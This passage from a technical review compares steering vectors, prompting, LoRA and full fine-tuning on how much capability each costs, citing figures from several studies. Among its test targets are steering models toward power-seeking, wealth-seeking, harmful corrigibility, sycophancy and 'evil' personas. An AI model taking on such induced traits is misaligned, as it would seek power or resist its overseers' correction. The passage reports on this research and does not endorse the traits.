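| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
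| Llama 70B | None | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The abstract reports that MMLU fell from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, but these figures compare Auto Steer with prompting. Compared with the unmodified models, Auto Steer lowered MMLU by 17.8 and 12.1 points.

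Prompting didn't reduce accuracy, but it changed behavior less than Auto Steer did, and in the larger model it hardly changed behavior. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much accuracy prompting would lose if it changed behavior as much as Auto Steer. The combined method gives a better comparison in the smaller model, where it produced more of the behavior than Auto Steer alone and kept more accuracy. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports a similar gap in text quality, with an average coherence of 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

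Accuracy losses varied widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. In the smaller model, accuracy stayed near 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers, but fell to 33.3% for emotion, 32.2% for humor and 24.7% for an educational style, where guessing would score 25%. Humor and emotion were almost absent from the unsteered answers and rose to about 4 or 5 with Auto Steer, so some of the largest losses came with the largest changes in behavior. Sprejer and colleagues also marked replies without an answer tag as wrong, so some of the loss may come from formatting errors, although they found that such replies were usually incoherent as well.

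Two years earlier, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, had reported almost no loss. They trained a vector v at one layer to make a reply that shows the target behavior more probable than one that shows the opposite:

$$\min_v \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,(\Delta_T - \Delta_O)\big)\right]$$

Δ_T and Δ_O are the changes in the log-probabilities of the target reply and the opposite reply when dv is added to the activations. The sign d is randomly set to 1 or −1, which trains the vector v to work in both directions. The constant β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original, and σ is the logistic function.

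Llama 2 7B Chat scored 45.9% on 1,710 MMLU questions without steering, and between 45.4% and 46.0% when steered with vectors for four traits at coefficients of 1 and −1. Mistral 7B scored 57.3% without steering and between 56.1% and 58.5% with it.

Weak steering in Cao and colleagues' study could explain the contrast with Auto Steer. A coefficient of 1 raised Llama's scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, from 1.67 to 2.38 for power-seeking, from 1.46 to 1.89 for wealth-seeking and from 1.50 to 1.62 for a harmful kind of corrigibility. When asked whether it would like to be president of the United States, the model was noncommittal at that strength and firmly said yes only at a coefficient of 2, where Cao and colleagues did not test MMLU. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a lower setting might have damaged capability far less. But the average change in behavior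 under Auto Steer was not obviously larger than the change in power-seeking, and the two studies used different scales, so their behavior scores can't show whether steering strength explains the contrast.

The tests also differed. Sprejer and colleagues required written reasoning, so steering could cause errors at many tokens, while Cao and colleagues mention no such step. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU stayed within 0.5% of its original level for five of six personas, even at strengths where the model's free text had collapsed. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model can still write a sound solution.

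The 2024 test was still somewhat sensitive to damage, however. Cao and colleagues added their vectors at every token, including those in the prompt, and when Bhandari and Wade steered strongly in the same way, MMLU scores fell sharply. The steady scores in the 2024 test are therefore reasonable evidence that mild steering left the model able to read and answer short questions.

Training on complete replies may also have produced a vector that damages capability less than Auto Steer's feature edits do, but neither study compared the two methods on the same test. Dose and test format are better supported explanations. To separate the effects of all three, an experimenter could run the trained vectors at a coefficient of 2 and Auto Steer below its default strength, using the same model and the same questions with written reasoning.

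### Steering only selected attention heads

A vector computed from the residual stream can pick up information unrelated to the target behavior. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this causes much of the incoherence, and looked for the attention heads where a persona first appears. For each head i they computed a difference vector f_i from the head's output and gave the head the score

$$s_i = (f_i W_i)\cdot f$$

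where W_i maps the head's output into the residual stream and f is the difference vector for the whole attention layer. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B scored highest for almost every persona. (Hallucination in Qwen used three heads in layer 19.) When the experimenters set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, prompted personas weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable.

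They then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream after the MLP. The table gives a conservative estimate of the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or higher.

| Trait added | Qwen, residual stream | Qwen, three heads | Llama, residual stream | Llama, three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 10.7 | 40.8 | 5.5 | 47.1 |
| Sycophancy | 9.6 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
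| Hallucination | 26.0 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| Defeatism | 3.6 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 23.2 |
| Passion | 90.0 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| Evil | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |

Steering the heads made a large difference for humor in both models. It made little difference for passion, which was easy to add either way, or for evil, which neither method could add coherently. Steering the residual stream between the attention step and the MLP helped somewhat, reaching 12.4 for humor in Qwen and 20.1 in Llama. When the experimenters used steering to suppress a persona the prompt had requested, steering the three heads worked best for all six personas in both models.

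Better coherence did not always come with better capability. When Izawa and colleagues added harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes preserved MMLU and instruction-following scores better than steering attention heads. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers. In one of them, Gemma 3 12B, coherence stayed high even at the highest trait scores, so the trade-off between trait strength and coherence varies between models.

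Steering some heads can also damage capability more than steering others. In *Don't Lose Focus*, steering only the 20% of heads with the highest rerouting risk gave scores of 54.5 for truthfulness and 43.8 for capability. Steering only the other 80% raised these to 58.2 and 56.6. Yet steering the high-risk heads affected truthfulness more than steering an equal number of heads selected for distinguishing truthful from untruthful examples. Experimenters who pick heads only for their effect on behavior may therefore pick the most damaging ones, so they should also test each selection on capability.

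## Full fine-tuning against LoRA when both learn the target equally well

Whether a comparison of steering with training is fair depends partly on which training method the experimenter picks. When LoRA and full fine-tuning learn the target equally well, LoRA often forgets less. The gap was wide in one experiment on code, but in other experiments the two methods forgot about the same amount. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can change which method forgets less.

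### How training overwrites unrelated abilities

The training loss is an average over the examples in the training data. If those are all Python problems, a chemistry question contributes nothing to the loss, so the gradient does not favor keeping the chemistry answer right. Pandey notes in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the standard objective has no penalty for interfering with what the model learned earlier.

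Training on one input also changes the outputs for others, because they share weights. Take a single linear layer, let x be its input on a training example, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One update with learning rate η adds −ηgxᵀ to the weight matrix. For an unrelated input z, the output then changes by

$$-\eta\,(x\cdot z)\,g$$

The change has the same direction for every input, and its size depends on the dot product of z and x. Training on (1, 2) changes the output for (1, 2) by 5 units, because its dot product with itself is 5. It also changes the output for (0, 1) by 2 units and the output for (3, −1) by 1. Only inputs at right angles to (1, 2) keep their old outputs.

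LoRA doesn't remove this overlap. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive LoRA's first update, and it follows that the output for z changes by

$$-\eta\,s^2\,(Ax\cdot Az)\,g$$

where s is a constant that scales the adapter. The dot product now compares the two inputs after A has reduced them to r numbers, and inputs at right angles can still overlap there. With A = (1, 0), the inputs (1, 2) and (2, −1) become 1 and 2. Training on the first therefore changes the output for the second, which a full fine-tuning step would have left alone.

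The harm also depends on how sensitive the old abilities are to each weight. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, approximate the loss on old data after a weight change Δ, written as one long vector, by

$$L_{\text{old}}(W+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

There is no term proportional to Δ because earlier training has brought this loss close to a minimum. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the harm, just as doubling a small steering coefficient quadruples the KL divergence. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. This curvature varies widely, so a small weight change in a sharply curved direction can cause more forgetting than a large one in a flatter direction.

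### The 2024 result

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 by training Llama 2 7B on code or math. They first searched for the learning rate at which each method learned best. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used a smaller set of questions and answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for math), with up to 16 passes through the data.

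They measured learning with GSM8K for math and HumanEval for code. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and each solution has to pass automatic tests. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC's challenge set, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The table shows this average after the longest training, so higher numbers mean less forgetting.

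| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Math, continued pretraining | 0.618 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Math, instruction tuning | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, and about the same amount when trained on math. But it also learned less. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 0.263 on HumanEval and the rank-256 adapter scored 0.224. As Biderman and colleagues point out, a model that changes less will trivially forget less. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier would also have reduced its forgetting.

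Their detailed results include pairs of models with similar values on one of the two scores, which allows a rough matched comparison. All the adapters here have rank 256.

| Training | Method | Amount of training | Target score | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | Full | 4 billion tokens | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Code, continued pretraining | LoRA | 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.617 |
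| Code, instruction tuning | Full | 8 passes | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Code, instruction tuning | LoRA | 4 passes | 0.498 | 0.631 |
| Math, continued pretraining | Full | 4 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Math, continued pretraining | LoRA | 16 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.620 |
| Math, instruction tuning | Full | 2 passes | 0.641 | 0.599 |
| Math, instruction tuning | LoRA | 4 passes | 0.625 | 0.599 |

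In code pretraining, comparing the two methods at equal target performance shrinks LoRA's lead in retained accuracy from 7.2 points to 1.8. In code instruction tuning the lead is 18.5 points, partly because full fine-tuning needed four extra passes to gain its last few points on HumanEval. After four passes it scored 0.470, solving about four fewer problems, and its retained accuracy was 0.512. LoRA's lead was still large, at 12 points.

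On math, full fine-tuning learned slightly more and retained as much or more, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. A rank-64 adapter scored 0.624 after instruction tuning and retained 0.608, as good a tradeoff as any in the last two rows. Biderman and colleagues cautiously concluded that LoRA seemed preferable for code and full fine-tuning for math.

### Models with nearly equal accuracy

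Shuttleworth and colleagues compared full fine-tuning and LoRA at equal accuracy on the target task. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small model that classifies text, on six tasks such as spotting duplicate questions and checking facts. To measure forgetting, they tested how well each model still predicted missing words in a sample of its pretraining text. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after training on each of the six tasks.

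On four tasks, every adapter came within about a point of full fine-tuning's accuracy, but on the two commonsense tests the rank-64 adapter was 3 to 4 points behind. The study used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, so a lower one might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting. For Llama 2 7B, it reused the models Biderman and colleagues had trained, so that part doesn't independently confirm the 2024 result.

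On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA adapters trained at different learning rates had similar accuracy after five passes over the training data, but higher rates caused more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Two common choices for the adapter's scaling constant also gave about the same accuracy, but one caused much more forgetting.

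### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to new directions in the weight matrices, which they call intruder dimensions. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece works like a rank-1 adapter that reads v_i and adds the output direction u_i, with strength σ_i. After fine-tuning, the matrix has a new set of output directions u′_j. One of these is an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original ones:

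$$\max_i\,\cos(u'_j,\,u_i) < \varepsilon$$

Among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, LoRA models had many intruders and fully fine-tuned models had almost none. This held for a wide range of values of the similarity threshold ε. Low rank probably contributes, since adding a large enough rank-1 matrix in a random direction creates a strong new direction. A math adapter of rank 2,048 had no intruders.

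Models with more intruders forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama 2. The number of intruders had no significant correlation with accuracy on the target task. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the experimenters took the strongest one in each fine-tuned matrix and multiplied its strength by λ:

$$W' = W_{\text{tuned}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\,u v^\top$$

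Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table gives the percentage change in target accuracy and in forgetting for the Llama 2 adapters after instruction tuning.

| Adapter | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, rank 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Math, rank 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
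| Code, rank 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

Scaling down the intruders in the rank-256 math adapter removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. Scaling down original directions of similar strength increased forgetting, so the benefit is specific to intruders. But the rank-16 math adapter lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3, so its intruders also held part of what it had learned.

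An adapter can therefore forget more than it needs to in order to reach its target score. Sliwa and colleagues found the same when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters. Ordinary LoRA reached 24.8% on the target and retained 60.9% on the three benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues used. With a mild penalty on the size of the weight change, LoRA again reached 24.8% on the target but retained 63.3%. A stronger penalty raised retention to 65.7% but cut the target score to 18.4%. The two adapters with equal target scores differ by 2.4 points in retention, which is more than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal target scores in code pretraining.

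### How the learning rate can reverse the ranking

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes the 2024 result to the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues used the rate at which each method learned best, and the newer paper reproduces LoRA's advantage when rates are chosen this way. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less. Among the rates tested, there was always one at which full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, which the paper argues reduces forgetting, so developers who use a different optimizer may not see the same advantage.

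Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that a low learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model usually still missed the target score, even after more passes through the data.

LoRA is more sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares the methods on classifying unsafe prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6%, 0.2 points below its score at its best rate, and LoRA scored 82.6%, 3.4 points below its own. Some studies may therefore have found that LoRA "learns less" partly because they used default settings, though Biderman and colleagues tuned both methods.

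In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), full fine-tuning and LoRA each corrected 24.8% of the MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B had previously got wrong. Full fine-tuning lost 21.4% of the answers the model had previously got right, and LoRA lost 20.1%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, LoRA lost slightly more (50.4% against 46.5%), and on two other benchmarks the methods were within a point of each other. The lost answers came from the same benchmarks as the corrected ones, so this tests interference within a subject more than damage to unrelated abilities.

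*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with its variants and finds that LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

### Opposite results when tasks follow one another

Training on several tasks in a row has given contradictory results. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Performance on the earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, and each task added its own intruder dimensions.

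Pandey trained BERT, another small text classifier, on four tasks in sequence and found the reverse. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6. But full fine-tuning still finished with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the points lost on the three earlier tasks gives the average accuracy right after each task was learned. This was about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA, so LoRA had less to forget because it had learned far less.

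The learning rate probably explains much of this. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, although Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues used a rate more than seven times as high for an adapter of the same rank. Pandey's lower rate may have kept LoRA from learning the tasks, while the higher one let it learn and then overwrite them.

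Pandey also froze different shares of BERT's weights and found that forgetting fell sharply once more than 95% were frozen. Pandey takes this as evidence that freezing protects old abilities more than low rank does. But freezing more weights also reduces the model's capacity to learn the target, so this comparison should also be made between models that have learned it equally well.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

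If neither the method nor the size of the weight change reliably predicts forgetting, the change in the model's output might do better. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions or tool use, and measured the average KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the trained model π on prompts from the new task:

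$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

A curve fitted to this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, which could be trained many more times, it explained 96%, compared with 34–58% for measures of weight change and 52–55% for measures of activation change.

Two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence from the original model because many prompts have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose answers A and B are both right, C is wrong, and the original model gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. One trained model gives 72%, 24% and 4%, and another gives 4%, 92% and 4%. Both are right 96% of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.18 for the first and 1.64 for the second.

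Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model closer to where it started, because the model learns from answers it already gives. Supervised data may contain only different answers, and training on them pulls the model further away. But when Shenfeld and colleagues trained an image classifier on labels chosen to minimize KL divergence from the original model, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

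Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence did not always track forgetting in their experiments, but they agree that learning from the model's own answers protects old abilities. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU questions, supervised training on another model's answers raised its MMLU score by 9.4 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 14.6. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 8.4 points and lowered the average by only 0.2. In two Qwen models, supervised training also caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers before each pass. The source of the training answers can therefore matter as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

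Neither study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. If the KL result applies here, whichever method shifts the output probabilities less should cause less forgetting at equal target scores. The same may well hold for steering.

### Evidence on behavior instead of tasks

Most of these experiments taught the model to get more answers right. A developer who wants less flattery or a different writing style may need a smaller change, but none of the experiments trained a style or persona. In the closest test, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a broad mix of conversations, reasoning, math and code, and had GPT-4 rate how well it handled 80 conversations. The original model scored 2.74 out of 10.

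| Passes | Method | Conversation rating | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full fine-tuning | 5.83 | 0.660 |
| 2 | LoRA, rank 256 | 5.79 | 0.653 |
| 6 | Full fine-tuning | 5.86 | 0.621 |
| 6 | LoRA, rank 256 | 5.89 | 0.629 |
| 6 | LoRA, rank 16 | 5.71 | 0.657 |

With so few conversations, the ratings are too close to separate the methods. After two passes, full fine-tuning had retained 0.7 points more accuracy than LoRA. Four more passes of full fine-tuning lowered its retained accuracy by 3.9 points but barely changed its rating. An experimenter who compares steering with a model trained for six passes would therefore overstate how much accuracy weight updates must lose to produce the behavior.

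## Steering measured against weight updates for the same behavior

Several studies have applied steering and training to the same model and the same target behavior. None of those below tuned both methods to the same behavioral score and then tested both on a broad set of capabilities. Some still include pairs of steered and trained models whose behavior scores happen to be equal. In others, one method did better on both behavior and capability, so it should keep its capability advantage after matching. Where behavior scores are closest, the capability differences between steering and training are small. The large differences favor steering in some comparisons and training in others, and they depend heavily on which steering method was compared with which adapter.

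### Separating preference from usable output

Xu and colleagues, who wrote all three interventions as changes to a layer's matrix and bias, also compared them in experiments. Each of their test questions q comes with two answers. A_p shows the target concept and A_n shows its opposite, such as a favorable and an unfavorable restaurant review. The loss of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, written L_p and L_n. The difference between the losses measures how strongly the model prefers the target:

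$$\text{preference log-odds} = \log\frac{P(A_p\mid q)}{P(A_n\mid q)} = L_n - L_p$$

The second measure, utility, covers whether the model still produces a coherent reply to the request, whichever side the reply takes. It adds the probabilities of the two answers to get a total S, then takes the log-odds of that total:

$$\text{utility log-odds} = \log\frac{S}{1-S}$$

Suppose the model gives the favorable review a probability of 30% and the unfavorable one 10%. (Real reviews are far less probable than this.) Its preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and its utility is log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. An intervention that changes the probabilities to 36% and 4% raises preference to 2.2 and leaves utility unchanged. One that changes them to 18% and 2% has the same behavioral strength, because it also raises preference to 2.2, but it lowers utility to −1.4.

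This definition of utility counts only the two prepared answers as successes, so a model that writes an equally good review in different words loses utility. It also can't replace MMLU or GSM8K, because it includes no questions on unrelated subjects.

### Similar curves for all three interventions

Xu and colleagues intervened in one layer each of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added the steering vector to the residual stream. For the weight updates, they trained the MLP's output matrix either freely, which they call a local weight update, or through a LoRA adapter. The targets were psychopathic answers to a personality test, power-seeking, and ten concepts from the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A typical concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model has to work into replies to unrelated requests.

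They then multiplied each intervention by a range of positive and negative strengths m. Preference rose almost linearly with m at small strengths, then bent and finally leveled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as the strength grew in either direction, and then leveled off. Vectors, adapters and local weight updates all followed this pattern.

To explain it, Xu and colleagues assume that a model's activations on ordinary text stay close to a small region of the activation space, a manifold, and that later layers can interpret activations reliably only near it. An intervention moves the activation along a line that eventually leaves the region. They describe the remaining reliability for positive m by

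$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

Here m₊ is the strength at which the line passes closest to the manifold, L₊ sets how far the activation can move before reliability drops, and p₊ sets how steeply it drops. Negative strengths have their own three constants. Preference follows (αm + β)D(m) + b, because the intervention pushes towards the target while reliability decays. Utility follows β_uD_u(m) + b_u, which includes only the decay in reliability.

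With invented constants m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4, p₊ = 1, α = 1 and β_u = 3, and the others at zero, the two curves give:

| Strength | Reliability | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A strength of 4 produces no more preference than a strength of 1 and leaves a quarter of the utility.

These formulas fit the measurements closely. Averaged over the three targets, they explain 94% to 99% of the variation in preference and 98% to 99% of the variation in utility, depending on the model and training method. The worst single fit, for a LoRA adapter on the personality test, explains 83%. But the formulas have eight or nine adjustable constants and the curves are smooth, so they might fit nearly as well if the manifold explanation were wrong. Distance from the manifold is also assumed rather than measured.

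The similar shapes don't establish equal losses of capability either, because two methods can have curves of the same shape and still lose different amounts of utility at the same preference.

### Ties in the concept score

By accident, the free-text results contain settings where the behavior is equal. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. Xu and colleagues report the concept score and the harmonic mean of all three. They trained each form of intervention with three objectives. The first, SFT, raises the probability of answers that show the concept. RePS trains on preferences between answers. Their own objective, SPLIT, minimizes

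$$\lambda_p L_p + \lambda_n L_n + \gamma\,\max\big(0,\; \theta-(L_n-L_p)\big)$$

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility, and the last term increases preference until it reaches the margin θ.

Five pairs of trained interventions in the same model have exactly the same concept score:

| Model | Concept score | One intervention | Harmonic mean | The other | Harmonic mean |
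|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.85 | Local weights, SPLIT | 1.6225 | Vector, SPLIT | 1.6475 |
| Gemma | 1.775 | Local weights, RePS | 1.6362 | LoRA, SPLIT | 1.6412 |
| Qwen | 1.7375 | LoRA, SPLIT | 1.6362 | Vector, RePS | 1.6412 |
| Gemma | 1.70 | Vector, SFT | 1.4487 | Vector, RePS | 1.5550 |
| Qwen | 1.4875 | LoRA, SFT | 1.3175 | LoRA, RePS | 1.4013 |

In the first three rows, the interventions differ in form, and their harmonic means are at most 0.025 apart. With eight test prompts for each of ten concepts, a gap of 0.025 is 2 points in total over 80 replies, far too little to favor steering. In the last two rows, only the training objective differs, yet the gaps are 0.106 and 0.084.

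The results for a fourth objective support the same point more strongly. Xu and colleagues trained all three forms in Gemma with a version of DPO, a common method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. The concept scores were 0.525 for local weights, 0.55 for LoRA and 0.575 for the vector, only slightly above the original model's 0.475. With the other three objectives, every form scored above 1.6. A vector computed from differences, without training, scored 1.1625.

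In Qwen, local weight updates performed worse than vectors trained the same way. With SFT, the weight updates reached a concept score of 1.5375 and a harmonic mean of 1.1287, while the vector reached 1.575 and 1.58. Replies produced with the vector therefore expressed the concept slightly more and were much more usable. Training with SPLIT reduced the gap in the harmonic mean from 0.45 to 0.22. Gemma showed no such gap. The weight updates in Qwen may have overfitted, because a full matrix has many more parameters than a vector and each concept had only 64 training examples.

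These ties are the closest thing to a matched comparison of all three forms, but the experiments changed only one matrix in one layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer. A reply can also be relevant and fluent even if the model has become worse at arithmetic.

### SKOP and CAA against the same adapter

*Don't Lose Focus* includes the capability tests that the previous study lacks, such as IFBench, which checks whether replies obey exact instructions like a word count. GPT-4o rated power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility from 1 to 4, and the truthfulness scale runs from 0 to 100. The experimenters ran each steering method's capability tests at the coefficient that had the strongest effect on the target behavior, so the methods were tested at different behavioral strengths.

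| Measure | Gemma 9B, none | Gemma 9B, LoRA | Gemma 9B, CAA | Gemma 9B, SKOP | Llama 8B, none | Llama 8B, LoRA | Llama 8B, CAA | Llama 8B, SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.62 | 1.78 | 2.59 | 2.25 | 1.83 | 2.31 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.56 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.89 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.56 | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.72 | 1.94 | 2.68 | 2.79 | 3.19 |
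| Truthfulness | 67.5 | 70.8 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 65.9 |
| IFBench | 19.8 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 16.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| ARC | 59.0 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 56.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.2 | 49.3 | 35.2 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 52.6 | 27.5 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 35.5 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 75.2 | 29.0 | 14.0 | 66.6 |

CAA changed all four behaviors more than LoRA did and scored lower on all four capability tests, in both models. It may have scored lower because it changed behavior more. On Gemma, LoRA's change in behavior averaged about 42% of CAA's. If CAA's loss on GSM8K shrank in proportion, CAA would score about 53 at LoRA's strength, against LoRA's 35.5. The same estimate for Llama gives 39 against 29. These are guesses from a straight line between two points, and only a run with a smaller coefficient could show which method scores higher at equal strength.

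No such estimate is needed for SKOP, which removes the parts of a vector most likely to pull attention away from important tokens. In both models, it changed every behavior more than the adapter did and scored higher on every capability test. Lowering its coefficient until the behavior scores matched should raise its capability scores further.

These results may reflect a poor LoRA adapter rather than weight updates in general. On Gemma, the adapter raised power-seeking by only 0.16 on a four-point scale, yet the average GSM8K score across the four adapted behaviors fell by 43.5 points. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA that needs no judge, LoRA raised Llama's accuracy from 72.0% to 75.0%, while CAA raised it to 81.5% and SKOP to 84.2%. Unsuitable training settings may explain both LoRA's weak effect on behavior and the drop in GSM8K scores.

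The adapter's placement may be part of the problem. It had rank 16 and changed only the query and key projections of the attention layers, so it could influence behavior only by redirecting attention, which SKOP restricts to protect capability. An adapter in the MLP layers could have influenced behavior in another way. SKOP also used ordinary examples to find the attention patterns to protect, while LoRA's training included nothing comparable. Mixing ordinary text into LoRA's training data would have made the comparison fairer.

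Another experiment on Llama varied the number of truthfulness examples. SKOP produced more truthful answers than LoRA at every dataset size. With more examples, LoRA's average capability fell steadily, while SKOP's stayed about the same. If larger datasets also meant more training steps, some of LoRA's decline came from longer training, which a developer could avoid by stopping earlier. The paper includes LoRA only as a reference point, so the result shows just that a carefully designed vector beat one standard adapter by a wide margin.

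### AxBench, where LoRA usually came out ahead

On AxBench the usual order is the reverse. Wu and colleagues built it from 500 concepts and gave each method up to 144 training examples per concept. They chose the coefficient of each steering method on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. The table gives the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency for two layers of each Gemma 2 model. (The layer matters only for methods that steer at one layer, but each column also has its own set of concepts.)

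| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Vector from differences | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Vector trained with SFT | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

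Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting works best, followed by fine-tuning and then steering. Fine-tuning's second place depends partly on how they classify LoReFT. They count it as fine-tuning because it trains a low-rank edit, but the edit applies to activations, not weights. If LoReFT counts as steering, as activation edits do elsewhere in this comparison, then a form of steering beat LoRA in all four columns.

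ReFT-r1 is closer to an ordinary steering vector. It trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept, then adds that direction at test time with a fixed coefficient. Whether it could compete with LoRA depended on the choice of layer. It nearly tied with LoRA in the first column and beat it in the third, but fell well behind in the other two.

These combined scores don't compare the methods at equal behavioral strength. Wu and colleagues could also adjust the strength of steering through its coefficient, but they scored the fine-tuned models at a single strength. They tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts.

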